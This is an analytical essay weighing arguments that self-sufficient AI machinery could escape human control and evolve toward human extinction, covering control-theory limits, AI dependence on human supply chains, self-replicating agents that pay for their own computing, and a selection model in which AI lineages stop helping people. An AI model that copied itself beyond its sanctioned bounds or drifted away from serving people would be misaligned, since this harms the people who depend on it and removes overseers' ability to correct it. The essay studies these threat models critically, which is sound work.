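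None of these experiments involved selection over many generations, so they are evidence for the variation in step 3, not for the takeover in step 6. Some of the drift is easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a model that had become misaligned in the way Betley and colleagues described. They knew which model to repair because people had already noticed the change and had the original model to compare it with.

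## Limits of control by feedback

According to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, which hardly anyone disputes, no system can foresee or correct all its effects. An AI that kept its original goals through every copy could therefore still poison a river by mistake. According to step 5, preserving those goals would take more control than any system could have. Petillo describes this gap as a difference in kind, which no amount of extra computing could close.

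*Limits to Control* uses "fundamental limit" to mean a limit that comes from physics or from the way signals carry information, rather than a practical obstacle. Control theory and computer science have several proven limits of this kind. Whether they support step 5 depends on their assumptions.

### How the loop can fail

Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) goes through the five operations of the control loop and lists what could limit each. A sensor measures only its own surroundings, noise drowns out weak signals that travel far, and storing the readings usually means discarding detail. A model has to fit inside the machinery, which is smaller than the world it affects, and has to cover the behaviour of code that the machinery hasn't learned yet. Simulation may be too slow, because the only way to find the millionth step of some processes is to work through every step before it. To compare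 the results with its reference values, the machinery must weigh unlike effects against one another, such as cleaner air against warmer rivers. A correction takes time to work out, and it acts from particular places on effects that may have spread everywhere.

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. For the comparing step, Ellen mentions the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. No known method always finds the best set quickly, but fast methods come within 1 per cent of it. Keeping a planet habitable requires only an acceptable trade-off.

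People went through such a loop with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that industry adopted as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases would damage the ozone layer. Models still left out reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds, so they predicted slow thinning rather than the hole that was opening over Antarctica each spring. British scientists reported the hole from ground measurements in 1985. A satellite had already measured it, but its software had flagged the readings as possible errors. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, but the gases last for decades, so scientists expect the ozone there to recover only in the 2060s. The sensing, modelling and correction were all poor, as steps 1 and 2 would lead one to expect, but the loop still worked because the damage grew slowly enough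 for a late response.

Ellen argues that the losses at each operation compound. If each of the five operations handles 90 per cent of the harmful effects that reach it, the whole loop handles 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it handles 95 per cent. But the loop runs repeatedly, and if each run has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching a given effect, only about one effect in 8,500 escapes three runs. Repetition doesn't help with effects that no sensor can register, which matter most to Ellen's argument.

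### Variety, models and information

The best-known limit on regulation comes from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Let H stand for entropy, which measures variety in bits, so that 1,024 equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 10 bits (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). Ashby's law of requisite variety is then

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

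A regulator that faces 1,024 equally likely disturbances (10 bits) and has 16 responses (4 bits) must leave at least 6 bits of variety in the outcomes, which means at least 64 different outcomes.

This form of the law rests on the assumptions that the disturbance determines the response and that, under any one response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. The second assumption fails for a thermostat. The air molecules in a room have a vast number of possible arrangements, but a thermostat can regulate the room well with only two responses, heating on or off, because nearly all of those arrangements give the same temperature. If up to 2<sup>*K*</sup> disturbances lead to the same outcome under a given response, the minimum drops by *K* bits. In the earlier example, groups of 64 equivalent disturbances would reduce it to zero.

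The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, not to which are better, so all 64 could be fit for human life. To derive step 5 from the law, Landry and Ellen would have to show that new components add dangerous disturbances faster than they add useful responses, and that the environment does not absorb the excess disturbances.

Ellen also refers to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In a summary of Yampolskiy's work on controllability, von Wendt and Ellen use it to argue that people cannot control a superintelligent system because they cannot model it. The theorem is narrower than its title. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, and they assume that it can respond to the system's exact state. They prove that the simplest such regulator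 always gives the same response to the same state. "Model" means only this rule for turning states into responses, such as "heat if the room is below 20 degrees". The theorem does not require a detailed representation of the room, and it does not cover regulators that are adequate but not optimal. Low entropy also does not imply safety, because a planet on which everything has died is very predictable.

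Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000) worked out how much a controller can gain from its measurements. Even without sensors, a controller can often reduce the uncertainty about a system's state. With sensors it can do better, but only up to a point:

reduction with feedback ≤ largest reduction without feedback + information gathered

Uncertainty and information are both measured in bits. Suppose a marble is equally likely to lie in any of eight grooves on a round tray, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. Turning the tray without looking leaves that uncertainty unchanged. A glance that narrows the marble's position to two grooves gives the controller 2 bits of information, so it can reduce the uncertainty to 1 bit but no further. If the tray were a bowl, the marble would roll to the bottom, and the uncertainty would fall without anyone looking.

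Ellen points out that control signals would be a tiny subset of all the physical signals passing through the environment. Touchette and Lloyd's bound means that a controller cannot correct a disturbance it has no information about, unless the disturbance dies away by itself. But the bound applies to whichever quantity the engineer wants to control, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, and few of the world's signals carry much information about that quantity. An engineer can also build machinery whose errors die away by themselves, as the marble's motion does in the bowl.

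### Programs that no general test can judge

Computer science supplies a different kind of limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a program could run another program, *P*, and then do something harmful. It would do harm only if *P* stops, so a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem.

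Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to superintelligence. Haider explains in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that they treat the AI as a program that takes the state of the world as input and may at some point execute an instruction called HarmHumans(). No procedure can decide, for every such program and every state of the world, whether the program will execute that instruction.

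Both results concern a tester who must give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. They do not rule out a tester who may answer "don't know", or one who has to judge only programs written to be easy to judge. The results also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, although checking all the states could take longer than the age of the universe.

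CompCert, a C compiler, shows what designing for checkability can achieve. Its makers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program requires. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested several compilers on random programs and found hundreds of bugs. Every mainstream compiler they tested silently produced wrong code in some cases. In CompCert, they found such errors only in parts that the proof did not cover, and after its makers fixed those, they found no more in six years of processor time.

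Landry makes a stronger claim than Rice's theorem supports. He argues that no program can even approximately determine, in a useful time, whether an arbitrary program has a property such as alignment. He adds that an AI counts as an arbitrary program because nobody, including the AI, can predict what it will learn. But machinery that cannot predict what it will learn can still be selective about which learned code it runs. It could run only new programs that come with a proof that they have the required property. This would exclude many harmless and useful programs, but that limitation is much weaker than the impossibility Landry claims.

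Landry could better reply that proofs about code cover only what the specification mentions. CompCert's bugs were outside the proof, and a factory's effect on a river is outside any program. Proving that a program will not harm people requires a mathematical description of the world that includes every way the program might harm them. Formal proof therefore replaces the problem of checking the machinery with that of describing its surroundings, which is subject to the earlier limits on sensing and modelling.

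### What the impossibility surveys support

Yampolskiy has collected results like these for years. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) was an early version of the survey that von Wendt and Ellen summarise. It draws on control theory, computing, philosophy, economics, cybersecurity and several other fields. One argument is that no AI can follow every direct order, because an AI told "Disobey!" would have to disobey in order to obey. A critic of the summary objected that such arguments depend on unusual meanings of words and prove nothing about whether control is impossible. The objection is fair to this example, since people could still control an AI very well if it failed only at paradoxical orders.

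Ellen takes the definition of control from *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), in which Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems by the mechanism behind them. They find that some are too specific to apply widely or rely on hidden assumptions, and conclude that the deductive theorems rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security. Haider similarly argues that complete control, which she defines as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios, is unattainable. She recommends managing the risk with methods that have a small error rate.

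These surveys support uncontainability only in part, because ruling out a 100 per cent guarantee does not rule out an acceptable one of, say, 99.9 per cent. They do not support convergence. Yampolskiy himself expects that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which would make little sense if extinction were certain whatever they did. He is also mostly concerned with people controlling a machine cleverer than they are, whereas step 5 is about machinery controlling its own parts. A superintelligence might be able to model those parts even if people cannot model the superintelligence.

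### Chaos and correction

A system is chaotic if small differences in its present state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times as large as today's, the forecast is good for about 20 days. Making today's measurements 1,000 times more accurate adds only about 20 more days. Even for a superintelligence, large improvements in sensors and computers would therefore extend such forecasts only a little.

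Petillo uses two physical systems to explain why this matters. In a gas, the molecules move chaotically but their effects average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. In the three-body problem, three objects orbit one another under gravity, and even a tiny inaccuracy in a simulation grows until the predicted paths are useless. How detailed an AI's model must be depends on which system the world resembles more.

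Errors average out only if they are independent. A million independent errors, each of one unit up or down, typically add up to about 1,000 units, because the total grows with the square root of their number. If they all go the same way, they add up to a million. Self-sufficient machinery would run standard code on standard parts, so many of its errors would be alike, which favours Petillo's side.

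But the three-body problem is a poor example of something nobody can control. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth holds it in an unstable balance. It would drift away if left alone, so its operators measure its path and correct it with short burns every few weeks. They don't have to predict where it would be in ten years without corrections. The instability also means that small corrections have large effects. NASA used this in the 1980s to send an old spacecraft with little fuel left past a comet, using small, well-timed burns and the Moon's gravity.

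Control theorists have worked out how much information such corrections require. In a linear system whose disturbances grow by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on in each round, the controller must receive more than

log₂ λ₁ + log₂ λ₂ + …

bits per round, counting only factors above 1. Any higher rate is enough, provided that the controller knows the system's equations and can act strongly enough on each growing disturbance. A disturbance that doubles every two days requires half a bit a day. A thousand of them would require 500 bits a day, about as much as a line of text.

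This result, the data-rate theorem, is the closest thing in control theory to a test of step 5, because it compares the control needed with the control available. Step 5 would hold in such a system only if the disturbances that threaten human life were too numerous for any sensors to keep up with, unknown to the machinery, or beyond the reach of its actuators. Chaos alone does not ensure any of these conditions.

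### The claimed inequality

Ellen expects too little control mainly because more intelligence requires more components to process information, and the number of ways components can interact grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. A hundred form 4,950 pairs and about 10<sup>30</sup> groups. If the capacity to monitor interactions grew only in proportion to the number of components, adding intelligence would reduce the share of interactions monitored and leave more of them open to natural selection.

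Petillo put the claim into a formula:

*y* = *x*<sup>*a*</sup> − *x*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *y* is the AI's effect on the world, with positive values good for people, and *x* is its capability. The exponent *a* describes how fast the power of its control system grows with capability, and *b* how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, an AI with a capability of 0.5 has an effect of 0.25, one with a capability of 2 has an effect of −2, and one with a capability of 10 has an effect of −90. If *b* is larger than *a*, the effect is positive only for AIs with a capability below 1.

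The formula restates the claim without proving it. Petillo identifies two premises that need support: that *b* is larger than *a*, and that an AI with a capability below 1 is too weak to avert disaster, for instance by stopping others from building dangerous AIs. Petillo does not know how to prove either, and found the control theory behind them too complex to follow. Someone debating Petillo challenged the second premise by suggesting that an AI aware of the problem could stop improving itself or make itself simpler. Petillo answered that a less restrained AI would then overtake it. That answer reintroduces competition between AIs, which the convergence argument is supposed not to need. A singleton that had already secured its position could be simple without being overtaken.

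As for the first premise, the number of possible interactions is a poor measure of how hard a system is to control. A million components form about 500 billion pairs, but if each connects to ten others, there are only 5 million links. Engineers limit connections to keep faults from spreading. Components also affect one another through heat, vibration and fumes, whether or not they are designed to connect, but many of these effects reach people only as a total. For example, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends on how much all the chimneys emit together, and a modest network of measuring stations can track it for the whole planet.

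A total is useful only for substances that somebody knows to measure, and the counting argument is stronger for the rest. Ten thousand industrial chemicals form nearly 50 million pairs, far more than anyone could test for joint effects on the body. If machinery invented new materials quickly, each one would add more untested pairs than the last. The machinery could keep most of these materials away from people, or use fewer of them, but its goals would have to favor doing so before it had identified the harmful ones.

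A commenter on *The Control Problem* thought that some intelligent systems in some worlds would succeed in managing their own evolution and others would fail. The commenter said that one could easily construct toy worlds in which control works, and asked what makes the real world different. Ellen replied with the inequality, and also reported another reader's view that it was "more asserted than proven". In response to that view, Ellen asked critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. This is a reasonable demand to make of somebody who wants to build such machinery, but it does not establish that control is impossible, and the burden of proving that falls on those who claim it.

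### The hashiness model

Landry and Anders Sandberg developed a toy model that might supply the missing proof. It represents the AI and its control system as functions that turn one string of binary digits into another. The functions vary in circuit complexity (the number of elementary logical operations they need) and *hashiness* (how thoroughly they mix information).

The name comes from cryptographic hash functions. One of these, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Changing one letter in the file flips about half of those bits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without running the function. A function at the other extreme might copy its input, so that changing one bit of the input changes the same bit of the output.

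In the model, the AI's outputs change the environment people live in, and that environment supplies the AI's next inputs. The control system has to restrict the AI to outputs that people can survive. Ellen's central question is how finely the lethal and harmless sequences of outputs are mixed.

A simplified case shows why mixing matters. Suppose a machine has a dial with a million settings, some safe and some lethal. If all the safe settings lie to the left of some point, a controller can find that point with about 20 tests by halving the range each time. But if a hash function has scattered the safe settings over the dial, the controller learns nothing about a setting's neighbours by testing it.

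Even so, a controller can use a hashy function if it can run the function before acting. Bitcoin miners, for example, search for an input whose hash falls below a target, and the network makes more than 10<sup>23</sup> attempts for each success. If one setting in 1,000 were safe, a controller would need about 1,000 trial runs to find one. Hashiness becomes a much bigger obstacle when the result also depends on future events. Each unknown bit doubles the number of cases, so 20 unknown bits require about a million trial runs for every setting, and 100 would make the search infeasible.

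Ellen intends the model to show uncontainability under conservative assumptions, with an AI much less hashy than a cryptographic function and a generous range of safe conditions. These assumptions largely determine the result. Control fails if the machinery and its environment together mix information heavily, but much of engineering consists of avoiding such combinations. Engineers design a bridge so that a slightly heavier lorry bends it only slightly more, and they would reject a design in which the extra weight sometimes had a drastic effect. Ellen would therefore have to show either that self-sufficient learning machinery cannot operate using only processes that mix information little, or that the living world is hashy even when the machinery disturbs it very little.

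Heavy mixing would also weaken the rest of the convergence argument. As Yudkowsky argued, cumulative selection needs a lasting link between a component's inherited traits and its success. If every small change in the surroundings scrambled a component's effects, a trait that helped it in one round would be no more likely than any other to help its copies in the next. Stronger hashiness therefore makes it harder for the machinery to steer, but it also makes consistent selection in any direction less likely. Convergence needs effects that are regular enough for selection to accumulate but irregular enough for an intelligent controller to miss. Such effects may well exist, but the model was not designed to show that they do.

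Ellen planned to use the model to establish uncontainability first, then extend it to convergence. A project with Sandberg and two mathematicians to put the model into mathematical notation aimed to draft at least one paper by the spring after it began. No finished paper setting out the theorem seems to have appeared.

### Delays, margins and overlooked causes

A controller can hold a system steady with imperfect corrections, provided they arrive in time. For example, a heating system might adjust the temperature every hour by half the error in its latest reading. If a draught cools the room by 1 degree an hour, the temperature settles 2 degrees below the target. It still settles if the readings are one or two hours old, but if they are three hours old, the system keeps correcting errors that have already gone, and the temperature swings more and more widely. *The Varieties Of The Technological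 Control Problem* (2019) makes the same contrast between a thermostat, which returns to its set point by itself, and more complex feedback systems, which can elude even well-trained operators.

Correcting more slowly makes the system less sensitive to delay. If it corrects only a tenth of the error each hour, it remains stable with readings up to 15 hours old, but the same draught now leaves the room 10 degrees too cold. Slow correction therefore works only where there is plenty of room for error, and a controller with poor information is safest when it stays far from any dangerous limit.

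Critics of the convergence argument expect a superintelligence to do that. They say it would not have to work at the limit of its abilities and could use its spare resources for backups, so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. A commenter in another discussion of *The Control Problem* granted that an aligned AI could not model everything in advance but thought it would still steer far better than people do. Ellen accepts that backups work well in aircraft, where engineers know what to protect and the software does not constantly change. But machinery that keeps learning and rebuilding itself could outgrow safeguards designed for an earlier version.

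Landry also takes his example of a failed safeguard from aviation. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but somebody might have if the seat beside the panel had been occupied. Boeing and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented this, and had tightened them after two earlier 737 MAX crashes. Landry imagines a worker who forgot the bolts because of a text message, and an inspector distracted by a quarrel at home. In his view, control fails when a controller overlooks a cause, often at a different level of detail from the one it was monitoring. Adding a second controller to monitor the first does not help if both overlook the same cause. Anyone modelling the relevant factors must first decide which ones they are, and the model itself cannot be used to make that decision.

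The actual cause was more ordinary than Landry's illustration. Workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and nobody recorded this, so no inspector checked that the bolts had been put back. Boeing knew that the bolts mattered. The accident shows that people do not always follow good procedures, but it does not show a limit on what any procedure could achieve. The rest of the system worked. The crew landed safely, and the regulator grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

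Landry's example is more persuasive about what happens after an accident. Engineers learn which factor they had left out, and this has made flying much safer, but people could not learn from an error that killed everyone. Landry adds that in ordinary engineering, the number of unknown factors falls as knowledge grows, whereas an AI that keeps learning and changing keeps creating new ones.

The danger depends on how fast the machinery changes. Suppose one new type of component in a million had an unforeseen effect that would kill everyone before any correction could work. Machinery that introduced 10,000 new types a year would almost certainly cause human extinction within 1,000 years. At 100 new types a year, the chance would be about 10 per cent, and careful testing or a slower pace would reduce it further. Nobody knows the true rate, and step 5 requires that extinction could not be prevented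 by any amount of testing or at any pace of change.

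## Dependence on people and what happens as it fades

Machinery that still needs people cannot keep harming them without limit, however badly it controls its side effects, because it would stop working if it killed the people who run its power stations and make its chips. The convergence argument therefore applies only once machinery is self-sufficient, which Ellen defines as being able to operate, maintain and produce its parts without human help.

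Dependence is an imperfect protection even before that point. Natural selection has no foresight, so machinery that needed people could still release something that killed everyone within a month. The machinery would then break down, but too late to save anybody. Dependence protects better against slow damage, because the machinery works less well as the people around it decline.

Cotra and Lee's test is whether AI systems could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that passing it requires deployment as well as ability. An AI capable of running every power station would fail if people still did those jobs and there were too few robots to take over.

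### Borderline cases

Suppose AI does all the work in a company and makes all its decisions, but the company buys its chips from factories that people run. The company fails the test because it could not replace its chips after everyone died, and it would probably lose its electricity long before the chips wore out. It would pass only if AI and robots also ran its suppliers, and their suppliers, all the way back to the mines.

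Some companies already use AI for work that employees would otherwise do. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who use teams of AI agents instead of employees, for everything from answering sales emails to monitoring finances. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that a start-up called Skyfall AI wants to go further. It hopes to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less and less human involvement. All of these businesses do their work on computers, which other people still make and power.

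A company like this needs people to supply chips and repairs, but it can pay for these without anyone's approval, and its suppliers may not know or care what it does. People could use its dependence to control it only if enough suppliers agreed to stop selling to it.

Software that rents its servers is even further from self-sufficiency, but selection could act on it sooner. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless described Automaton, a template for AI agents from a developer called Conway. An Automaton agent has to earn enough to pay for its own computing. It cuts its spending when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway also sells server time and access to AI models for digital currency, without requiring an account or proof of identity. If profitable agents paid for copies of themselves, and the copies inherited whatever had made them profitable,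 the conditions for natural selection would hold. Both useful work and fraud might spread this way. But the income and the servers would still come from an economy that people run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. That finding may already be out of date, because services like Conway's remove the obstacle of identity checks and the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems happened after the report was published. Even an AI that could copy itself onto any server would need people to keep the servers running.

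A robot factory that imports one part can look much closer to self-sufficiency than it is. Suppose its robots make everything in a new robot except the control chip. The factory might produce 99.9 per cent of each robot by weight, but if imports stopped, it could build only as many robots as it had chips in store. If a fifth of the working chips failed each year and there were no spares, about a tenth would still work after ten years. A large store of chips would keep the robots running longer, and a factory with a century's supply could do a great deal of damage in that time. Machines might therefore cause human extinction without being strictly self-sufficient, but if they lasted only as long as their stores, they could not go through the long evolution that step 6 describes.

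No factory comes that close in 2026. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots for decades, but it relies on outside suppliers for chips. Cotra describes even the most automated factories as still needing people to pick things up and put them down.

### What a closed supply chain would require

Chips would be among the hardest parts for AI to make without people. A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), and new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. The most advanced plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for this. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. Machinery that took over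 all the world's chips would have to start making new ones before too many of them failed.

The rest of the chain is less specialised but much longer. Planned Obsolescence lists some of the work robots would have to do, including mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers, and building data centres and power sources. To last, the machinery would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, protect itself against geomagnetic storms, and cope with heat and pollution from its own factories.

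Much of the knowledge behind this work is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He argues that thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

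They also disagree about the last few tasks in each job. Lee expects companies to pair cheap, specialised robots with a person who brings the parts and makes repairs, because robots with humanlike hands are fragile and expensive. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, somebody still has to be there. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, so better AI would let general-purpose machines take over many of the remaining tasks at the same time.

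Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to check, and she would like someone to do this and track the number as it falls. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could potentially get rid of everyone else and rely on a few coerced or willing helpers. For now, AI's expansion is creating work for people. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* examines whether the United States can find enough skilled tradespeople to build what AI needs through 2030.

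Space offers the clearest evidence about closure because supplies from Earth are easy to identify. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that no existing system can replicate or repair itself off the planet without those supplies. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that this need will decline in stages as machines become able to make more of what they use. The change would probably be gradual on Earth too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that people will help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, perhaps with AI designing them and managing the workers.

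A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines stages in this decline by how removing people or AI would change output. AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when it can produce some output without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down.

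Machinery could become self-sufficient in Ellen's sense soon after adequacy in the industries that produce AI. People would still be very useful to it at that point, so losing them would be a serious but not fatal setback. Machinery that kept people alive and working could outgrow machinery that did not, at least until supremacy. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few people left in the supply chain can be replaced, so the condition that triggers the convergence argument might be met without anyone noticing.

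### Helping people as insurance

A lineage of AI systems that depends on people does not necessarily gain an evolutionary advantage by helping them. If one lineage cures diseases and its rival does not, the healthier human population can maintain both, and the rival has used no resources on the cures. This weakens Butler's expectation that dependence on people would keep machines kind to them.

Lo and Zhao look for conditions under which selection would favour helping people. The individuals in their model are copies of AI systems, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Copies that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. In each round of training and deployment, a copy is either *aligned*, spending some of its resources on a service to people, or *self-directed*, putting all of them into making more copies. Each lineage passes on a probability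 of aligned behaviour, and selection acts on that probability, so the AI need not plan ahead or care about people.

Aligned behaviour can help a lineage survive because its copies tend to fail together. They share learned weights, data centres and suppliers, so one fault or power shortage can disable them all. OpenAI, for instance, reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a failure, people restore some of the copies, and they may prefer those that have been useful to them. Helping people is then a disadvantage in every round without a failure, but it improves a copy's chance of being restored after one.

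A lineage's size after many rounds is its starting size multiplied by its growth factor in each round. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses every copy ends with nothing, however high its average growth. Over the long run, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth, since adding the logarithms of growth factors corresponds to multiplying the factors themselves.

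### A worked example

Suppose one round in ten brings a shared failure, and each copy leaves the following number of copies for the next round:

| Behaviour | Normal round (90 per cent) | Failure (10 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 2 | 0 |
| Aligned | 1.5 | 1 |

If a share *f* of a lineage's copies are aligned, the lineage grows by a factor of 2 − 0.5*f* in a normal round and *f* in a failure. Its expected log growth is

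0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 ln *f*

This is highest where its slope is zero, so 0.1/*f* = 0.45/(2 − 0.5*f*), which gives *f* = 0.4. Selection favours a lineage whose copies help people 40 per cent of the time.

A wholly self-directed lineage has the highest average yield, 1.8 copies per round compared with 1.66 for the mixed lineage, but it dies out at the first failure. A wholly aligned lineage survives but grows more slowly than the mixed one. If both started at the same size, the mixed lineage would be about 1,400 times as large after 100 rounds with ten failures.

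Now suppose that self-directed copies also recover to 1 without help. Every copy then leaves one successor after a failure, whatever it did before, so aligned behaviour slows growth in normal rounds and brings no benefit. The favoured share falls from 40 per cent to zero. The only change is that the AI can repair itself; its goals, people's behaviour and the growth lost to aligned behaviour are the same as before.

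### The two thresholds

The general result also allows for human mistakes. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure and *c* the cost of aligned behaviour as a fraction of normal yield. People restore aligned copies with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* is their *targeting accuracy*. Let *a* be the lineage's capacity to restore its own copies, divided by people's capacity to restore them. If people offer only restoration, and *s* is above one half, the favoured share is

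*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of helping people as insurance, which in the example is 0.1/0.25, or 40 per cent. The term containing 1 − *s* subtracts the value of help that reaches self-directed copies anyway, and the term containing *a* subtracts the value of self-repair. All copies can repair themselves here, and human help comes on top. With the example's other numbers, the favoured shares are:

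| Self-repair relative to human help | Targeting 100 per cent accurate | 90 per cent accurate | 80 per cent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 per cent | 29 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 31 per cent | 18 per cent | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 22 per cent | 6 per cent | 0 |
| 30 per cent | 13 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, aligned behaviour disappears if people's targeting is less than about 76 per cent accurate, even if the AI cannot repair itself at all. Even with perfect targeting, it disappears once the AI's self-repair exceeds about 44 per cent of what people provide. The AI can therefore lose its evolutionary reason to help people well before it can do without them.

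Rarer failures make both thresholds stricter. In one case Lo and Zhao give, failures occur in 2 per cent of rounds and helping reduces yield by 10 per cent. Selection then favours helping at most about a fifth of the time, and not at all once self-repair reaches about 20 per cent of human help. More reliable AI systems would thus benefit less from being useful as insurance against failure.

People could also reward aligned copies in normal rounds, for example with extra computing power. If well-targeted rewards make up for what copies lose by helping, selection favours aligned behaviour all the time. In the example, the reward would have to be a quarter of normal yield if targeting were perfect. People can do this for as long as they have something the machinery can use, which Landry expects to end when the machinery becomes self-sufficient.

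These results assume that copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one model may instead all behave alike. An appendix to the paper shows that selection then favours either complete alignment or none. In the example with perfect targeting, such a lineage would be wholly aligned while self-repair was below about 8 per cent of human help, and wholly self-directed above that. Its behaviour would show no decline before that threshold.

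### How the incentive can disappear

Lineages may gain from investing in self-repair. In the example, a copy that helps people gives up a quarter of its normal yield and gets one extra successor after a failure, which is equivalent to four successors for a whole yield. If self-repair produced more than four for the same yield, selection would favour putting all the yield used for insurance into self-repair. The change would be abrupt, because keeping some of the less productive insurance has no advantage.

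Dependence can also fade without better technology. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of restoration, each AI copy receives less help as the copies become more numerous, while its own ability to recover stays the same. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. If self-repair starts at 10 per cent of human help in the example, selection initially favours 31 per cent aligned behaviour. It favours only 4 per cent once the AI population has quadrupled, and none beyond about 4.4 times the original population. The loss of aligned behaviour is permanent if the AI can keep growing without human help, as it can here. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the AI population, and aligned behaviour may return.

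Whether human help is spread thinner as AI copies multiply depends on the kind of help. A technician can replace only so many broken computers in a day, but a single software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one.

People may stop targeting their help, too. Finding out which systems behaved well takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the better behaviour that results, targeting is a public good. People who restore systems indiscriminately get the benefit without the effort, so selection favours them. In the example, if some people target perfectly and the rest choose at random, AI lineages gain from aligned behaviour only if at least about 53 per cent of people target.

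Targeting can sustain itself if the people who do it keep some of the benefit. More targeting leads to more aligned behaviour, which makes targeting more worthwhile. But targeting dies out if the share of participants who do it is below a critical level.

In the model, people inherit their habit of targeting or not, and those with the more successful habit leave more descendants. This process would be far too slow to matter over the next century. The same problem could arise much faster among companies, since one that skipped costly checks could undercut its rivals while still benefiting from any general improvement. But governments can pay for public goods or require them, as they do with food inspection, so the result supports funding evaluation more than it supports expecting evaluation to fail.

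### When help is not enough

Selection favours the amount of help that suits the AI lineage, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share of more than

harm / (harm + benefit)

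where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of self-directed and aligned activity. If the two are equally strong, people need more than half of AI activity to be aligned.

In the same example, with perfect targeting, self-repair at 10 per cent of human help, and no dilution, selection favours an aligned share of 31 per cent. If harm and benefit are equal, that is too little, and as long as the AI population can outgrow the human one without help, people eventually die out even though AI still spends nearly a third of its time helping them. If the harm were only a quarter as strong as the benefit, an aligned share of 20 per cent would be enough, and both populations would grow.

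If AI cannot repair itself at all, the human population does not dwindle to nothing under Lo and Zhao's assumptions. As their numbers fall, people restore fewer systems, so each failure does more damage to the AI population, which in turn does less harm to people. In one of their simulations, selection favours an aligned share of 20 per cent, but people need 32 per cent. The human population falls, the AI population collapses, people recover, and then AI starts to grow again, so people survive as a species but suffer repeated disasters.

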